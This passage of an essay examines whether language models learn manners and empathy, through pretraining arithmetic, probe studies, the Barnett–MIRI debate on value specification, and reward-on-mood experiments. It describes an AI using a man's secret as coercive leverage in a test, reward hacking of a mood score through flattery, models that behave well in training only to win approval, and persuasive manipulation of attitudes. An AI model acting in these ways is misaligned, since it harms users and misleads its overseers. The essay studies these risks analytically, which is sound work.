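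4. So capable models will respect feelings, manners and rank.

### Why predicting text takes some knowledge of manners

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so the loss is higher on surprising text than on predictable text.

Take a set of stories in which someone corrects a director, half of them in front of clients and half in private. Suppose the director is angry the next morning in 90 percent of the public cases and 10 percent of the private ones. A model that can't tell the two kinds of story apart can do no better than expect anger half the time, for an average loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A model that can tell them apart has an average loss of

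$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$$

Training changes a model in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it favours telling them apart. This holds even though the anger exists only in the director's mind, because that anger affects which words come next.

The same arithmetic suggests that models will learn little about customs that rarely affect the text they predict. If one passage in a million depends on whether people mind a newspaper at the dinner table, learning that custom lowers the average loss by almost nothing. This fits the models' poor predictions about such customs in Eriksson's survey. A model can also lower its loss by relying on a shallow cue, such as the phrase "in front of everyone", and then fail when a story indicates an audience in some other way.

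Hollowell found a map of emotions in a model with no post-training, which is direct evidence that learning to predict text is enough to produce one. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) covers three more small models, each with different post-training. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate empathic from unempathic text. One model was a version of Llama trained to drop its safety guardrails. The best probe for that model ranked an empathic text above an unempathic one 99.6 percent of the time, and the best probes for the other two did so every time. Removing 41 keywords related to empathy made no difference.

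This suggests that the information doesn't come from safety training. The researchers also see it as strong evidence of genuine empathic reasoning, but that goes too far, since a classifier may be able to separate two kinds of text by their style.

### A system that learns only from results

A chess program that learns by playing against itself has only positions and moves as data, and its reward depends on who wins, so information about feelings would improve neither its predictions nor its score. The original worry is right for a system like this, which would play as hard against a nervous seven-year-old at her own birthday party as against a grandmaster.

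Training with real people changes this only partly. A program that learned to haggle with shopkeepers and was rewarded only for the price would have to learn which offers insult them badly enough to end the conversation. It wouldn't have to learn about insults that shopkeepers tolerate to make a sale, and preventing those is a large part of what manners are for.

Reasoning models fall somewhere in between, because they are trained first on human text and then heavily on producing correct results. The later training does little to preserve a model's knowledge of etiquette, though it wouldn't obviously erase it. Nobody seems to have published a test of one model's social skills before and after such training.

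The closest available evidence comes from comparing related models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning and ordinary models from the same series on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, but the ordinary models did better in every pairing on ToMATO and in most comparisons on HiToM. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which uses established psychological tests and newly designed prompts, reaches a more favourable conclusion about reasoning models.

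These comparisons, like those in the cake experiment, can't isolate the effect of training for correct results. Still, if that training erased social information, the reasoning models should have lost on all three tests. Theory of mind also differs from manners. A puzzle about who knows where the keys are is partly an exercise in logic, and solving it doesn't show how much weight a model gives to anyone's feelings. Murthy and colleagues found that weight to be clearly lower in one of three reasoning models.

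### Barnett's argument

People disputed premise 2 before most of these tests existed. In 2023, some thought the best-known pessimists should become more hopeful because GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions sensibly and stay within ordinary moral limits. Matthew Barnett agreed up to a point in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He addressed Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

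Barnett discusses the *value identification problem*, which is how to specify to a machine which outcomes are good. He thinks a solution would be something people can consult to rate how good a described outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. In his view, an AI's understanding of people isn't enough, since it could understand them perfectly and still lie about it or stay silent. Barnett thinks GPT-4 is probably on the way to a solution. Developers could then, at least in principle, use its judgements as the objective of another system.

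He cites some of MIRI's older illustrations to show that it had expected this to be hard. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie could grant the wish in ways that leave her horribly hurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Language models seldom make this kind of mistake with ordinary requests.

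Barnett argues that MIRI considered two things hard, specifying human values and getting an AI to care about them, and that specifying them has turned out to be easier than expected. He doesn't think MIRI expected AIs to lack an understanding of human values, and he doesn't say that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value or that the identification problem is completely solved. Many readers missed these qualifications. A year later Barnett stood by the argument but regretted his careless wording. He restated the argument in terms of behaviour, saying that people had feared an AI that rigidly pursues a badly written goal, whereas language models usually do what the user meant.

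This idea is quite attractive when applied to manners. A system that scored only whether the clients got the right sales figure could use a language model to rate how rude it would be to interrupt the director, and lower the score accordingly. Judging by the etiquette surveys, the rating would usually be good for an American office and less reliable for an Algerian one.

### The genie's missing motive

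Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* argues that an AI might understand what people mean and still have no motive to do it. He was arguing against the idea that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what people meant. In his example, a man asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that this disaster is impossible, because the superintelligence must have been clever enough to understand him and powerful enough to help, and nobody built it to hate him. He overlooks the possibility that it understood him but had no motive to do what he meant.

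Much of the essay is about the order of events. Programmers have to set the AI's goals while it is still primitive, when neither they nor the AI fully understands human values. The later version understands those values very well but uses that understanding to pursue the goals it already has. By then, its makers can no longer ask it what goals they should have given it.

Barnett points out that the genie in this essay cares about the objective it received and follows it so exactly that it defeats the programmers' intentions. He therefore counts the essay as evidence that MIRI did worry about specifying values. That reading seems fair, though the essay also gives a reason why better understanding would not help if it came late.

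Language models learn about tact during pretraining, before post-training has shaped most of their behaviour, so the concept is already available when developers try to give them goals. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't attach a desire to it. This difference weakens the comparison between training and evolution, but a model can still have a concept of tact without having tact as a goal.

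### Predictions and preferences

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never doubted a superintelligence would predict people accurately. He argued that getting something into an AI's preferences is hard, whereas getting it into the AI's predictions is straightforward in theory. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would include them if anyone could build it, but a lack of smooth bearings isn't what prevents that. Barnett objected, with some justification, that he had already granted the difference between understanding and caring.

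Soares answered Barnett's actual claim more directly. He thinks the hard part of specifying values is finding something that stays good when an extremely capable system pursues it as hard as it can. He thinks ordinary people can't name such a thing directly either, so a model that judges as well as they do hasn't solved the problem. He doesn't consider everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, to be the hard part.

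Another reply in the same discussion poses the biggest problem for anyone reassured by test scores. It argues that as a model improves, tact becomes easier to single out as a goal, but so does everything else the model has information about, including "whatever the raters will approve of". A model that predicts nearly everyone's opinion of a belch in church is also well equipped to seek approval. The outcome depends on whether training makes a model care about tact or about one of the alternatives that earn the same reward.

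The pessimists' argument also has a gap. One reader asked how anybody knows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have some of them. Pretraining rewarded GPT-4 for prediction, but that doesn't settle what the resulting system is like inside. Anthropic's steering experiments are a first step toward answering that question.

Much of the quarrel comes from running together different versions of the worry:

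| Version | Barnett | Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| An AI won't know what people value | Rejects it | Reject it |
| Nobody can specify what people value in a form a machine can use | Thinks GPT-4 has made it much less plausible | Think it still holds for goals that a very powerful AI could safely pursue |
| An AI will know what people value and not care | Leaves it open | Regard it as the main danger |

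Quizzes on emotion and etiquette provide evidence about the top row and, to some extent, the middle row, but even a perfect score on all of them would provide no evidence about the bottom row.

### Caring in the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares now also argue that a little caring would not be enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, they accept that an AI might have some humanlike drives. But they deny that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice. An AI can act nicely in training for many reasons, they say, and most of those reasons would not lead it to act nicely once it could reshape the world.

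Yudkowsky and Soares also expect preferences to interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly want to change some things about them. Even a preference for "people getting what they want" could be satisfied in harmful ways. An AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for everyone's destruction, or it might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. They offer these as illustrations and expect reality to be stranger.

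Mind-dependent values seem particularly open to this kind of distortion. Lead in a river is poisonous whatever anyone thinks of it, but a remark stops being rude once nobody minds it. A system with a strong goal of preventing offense could therefore achieve it by making people impossible to offend. Manners have changed a great deal, and people generally don't mind that, but they want to make the changes themselves, and a system would have to respect that preference too.

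This argument is about AIs with enormous power. An office assistant with a slightly wrong idea of tact writes some stiff emails, and people can complain about them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also disputes that safety depends on AIs wanting the same long-term outcomes as people. The essay puts more weight on motives to reject dangerous actions, much as a decent employee won't read a colleague's private letters, regardless of the benefits. These motives don't need to resemble human ones, as long as they keep working in the situations the AI actually encounters.

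On this view, an AI could be safe without any sense of etiquette, or very tactful but unsafe. But refusing to do dangerous things doesn't make an AI considerate, so anyone who wants it to respect manners still has to find a way to train it to do that.

### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Developers can base a model's training reward on how users feel. In *RLVER*, researchers at Tencent had the small model Qwen2.5-7B talk to simulated users with problems such as academic stress or a conflict with someone close. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played each user, with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each of Qwen's replies, DeepSeek worked out how the user would feel and updated a mood score from 0 to 100. Qwen's reward was the final score divided by 100.

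The researchers compared two training algorithms, with and without written reasoning before each reply. The best combination gave these results:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood score, emotional support | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Conversations ending at the top of the scale (%) | 2 | 42 |
| Conversations ending below 10 (%) | 76 | 9 |
| Average mood score, everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
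| Mathematics (%) | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming (%) | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions (%) | 70.4 | 68.6 |

A score of 79.2 is close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. The loss in mathematics is six problems out of 500. Leaving feelings out of the reward is therefore a choice, and including them need not make a model noticeably worse at mathematics.

The researchers use the word "verifiable" loosely when they describe the reward. An arithmetic answer is right or wrong whatever the checker thinks, but here there is no real person's mood to check DeepSeek-V3's score against. The score does correlate with a psychological questionnaire about relationships, so it isn't arbitrary. But DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the final test by default, and Qwen may partly have learned what DeepSeek-V3 scores highly.

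The researchers give several reasons for thinking that Qwen didn't game the score. Its gains didn't come simply from writing more, and it didn't fall back on quick advice. It still scored 59.6 with a more demanding simulated user that it hadn't trained with. These checks are sensible, but they don't test for flattery. Praise became much more frequent during training, along with deeper forms of empathy, and a model that had learned to flatter would show similar results. Telling the difference would require users whose mood and interests conflict, such as one who wants to hear that his plan to quit his job and day-trade is brilliant.

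Qwen was also instructed to make a friend feel better, so the experiment doesn't show that it would be considerate unprompted. Replies with wrongly formatted reasoning got no reward, but otherwise the reward depended only on the user's mood, so Qwen never had to choose between the user's feelings and another substantial goal.

The researchers then trained Qwen with the demanding user, who accepted fewer of its approaches and revealed less about feelings and needs. Qwen scored only 66.4 on the ordinary test, and only 19.8 when it trained without written reasoning. The researchers suggest that a strict, reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. This could be a problem for teaching manners, because polite people often hide their discomfort to save the model's face or their own, so a model that learns from the feelings users show will learn least from them. The demanding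 user was both stricter and more reserved, so the experiment can't show which trait lowered the scores.

### When a good score becomes a target

A score can be accurate enough to grade replies and still be a bad thing to maximise. Suppose one reply in 100 would delight the simulated user through harmful flattery, and the scores of all the others are right. If a system picks the highest-scoring of $n$ random replies, the chance that the flattering one is available to it is

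$$1 - 0.99^n$$

That probability is 3 percent for three replies and 99 percent for 500. Reinforcement learning searches through very many replies, so it is likely to find such flaws if they exist. This is Soares's objection on a small scale, and it shows how a model's judgement of what is good might be useful as advice but still be a poor objective for training.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding the wrong part of kindness, such as a warm manner, does harm. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, warmth training raised the error rates of five models by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models gave worse medical advice and promoted conspiracy theories more often.

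*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues, as its title says, that empathy itself is not to blame. In one experiment, the researchers trained the same Qwen model with a reward centred on empathy, which combines three ratings from an AI judge. The ratings cover whether the model grasps the user's point of view, how warmly it writes, and whether it meets the user's unspoken need. The reward uses their harmonic mean, which one low rating pulls down sharply. Ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of only

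$$\frac{3}{1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1} \approx 0.25$$

A warm tone therefore can't make up for a reply that misses what the user needs. Training improved the model's empathy but didn't correct its sycophancy. The two studies may well be compatible, since sounding warm is a different goal from understanding what someone needs. But a developer who wants a model to stop flattering people probably has to reward it for that separately.

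### Understanding in the service of another goal

Someone who understands your feelings can also use them to get something from you, as Claude did when it used a frightened man's secret as leverage in Anthropic's coercion test. Persuasion is a milder case. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. People also found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers.

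However, AI's edge probably didn't come from empathy. In the related studies of political attitudes, AI persuaders beat champion debaters even after the debaters were coached. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters vanished. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The experiments show that models can be very effective in pursuing a goal somebody else sets, but they provide little evidence about whether insight into feelings helps.

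Manners and rank are mind-dependent values that rest on people's attitudes, so a system that can change attitudes can change the values it is supposed to respect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single conversation shifted opinions about policy by an average of 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, but the shift had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later. People may hold on to their manners more or less firmly than their policy opinions. Many people also talk to chatbots every day, and repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect.

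### What would change each side's mind

People reassured by the scores should worry if a model's behaviour gets worse while its scores stay high. Training for correct results, for example, might leave a model's answers about etiquette intact but make it less and less willing to sacrifice anything to spare someone embarrassment. Barnett offered to bet that AIs would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. He would have to reconsider if they couldn't, and his larger hope would be less plausible if systems trained on a model's judgements kept finding outcomes that the model approved of and people hated.

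It is harder to say what would persuade Yudkowsky and Soares. Good behaviour in training doesn't, because a system that wanted only approval would behave well too. When Barnett pressed Soares for a prediction, Soares imagined the next models being trained only on text from before 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect them to come up with the idea that the machines should do what people would want on reflection. But he called this only a tangential test, and it seems to measure originality more than concern for anyone.

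More relevant evidence would be a model giving up reward to spare someone's feelings when it has good reason to believe nobody will find out. Researchers would also have to trace the choice to the same internal representation in situations quite unlike the model's training. Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that a far more powerful system will have options no weaker one had. That may be true, but if no result from a weaker system can count against their view, no safe experiment can settle the question.

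One version of the worry, that outcome training makes a system blind to feelings, is much easier to test. Researchers could take the trained Qwen that scored 79.2 on *RLVER*'s mood test, reward it only for correct mathematics, and measure how much of that score remains. Untrained Qwen would be a poor subject because it scores only 13.3, which leaves little room for a drop.
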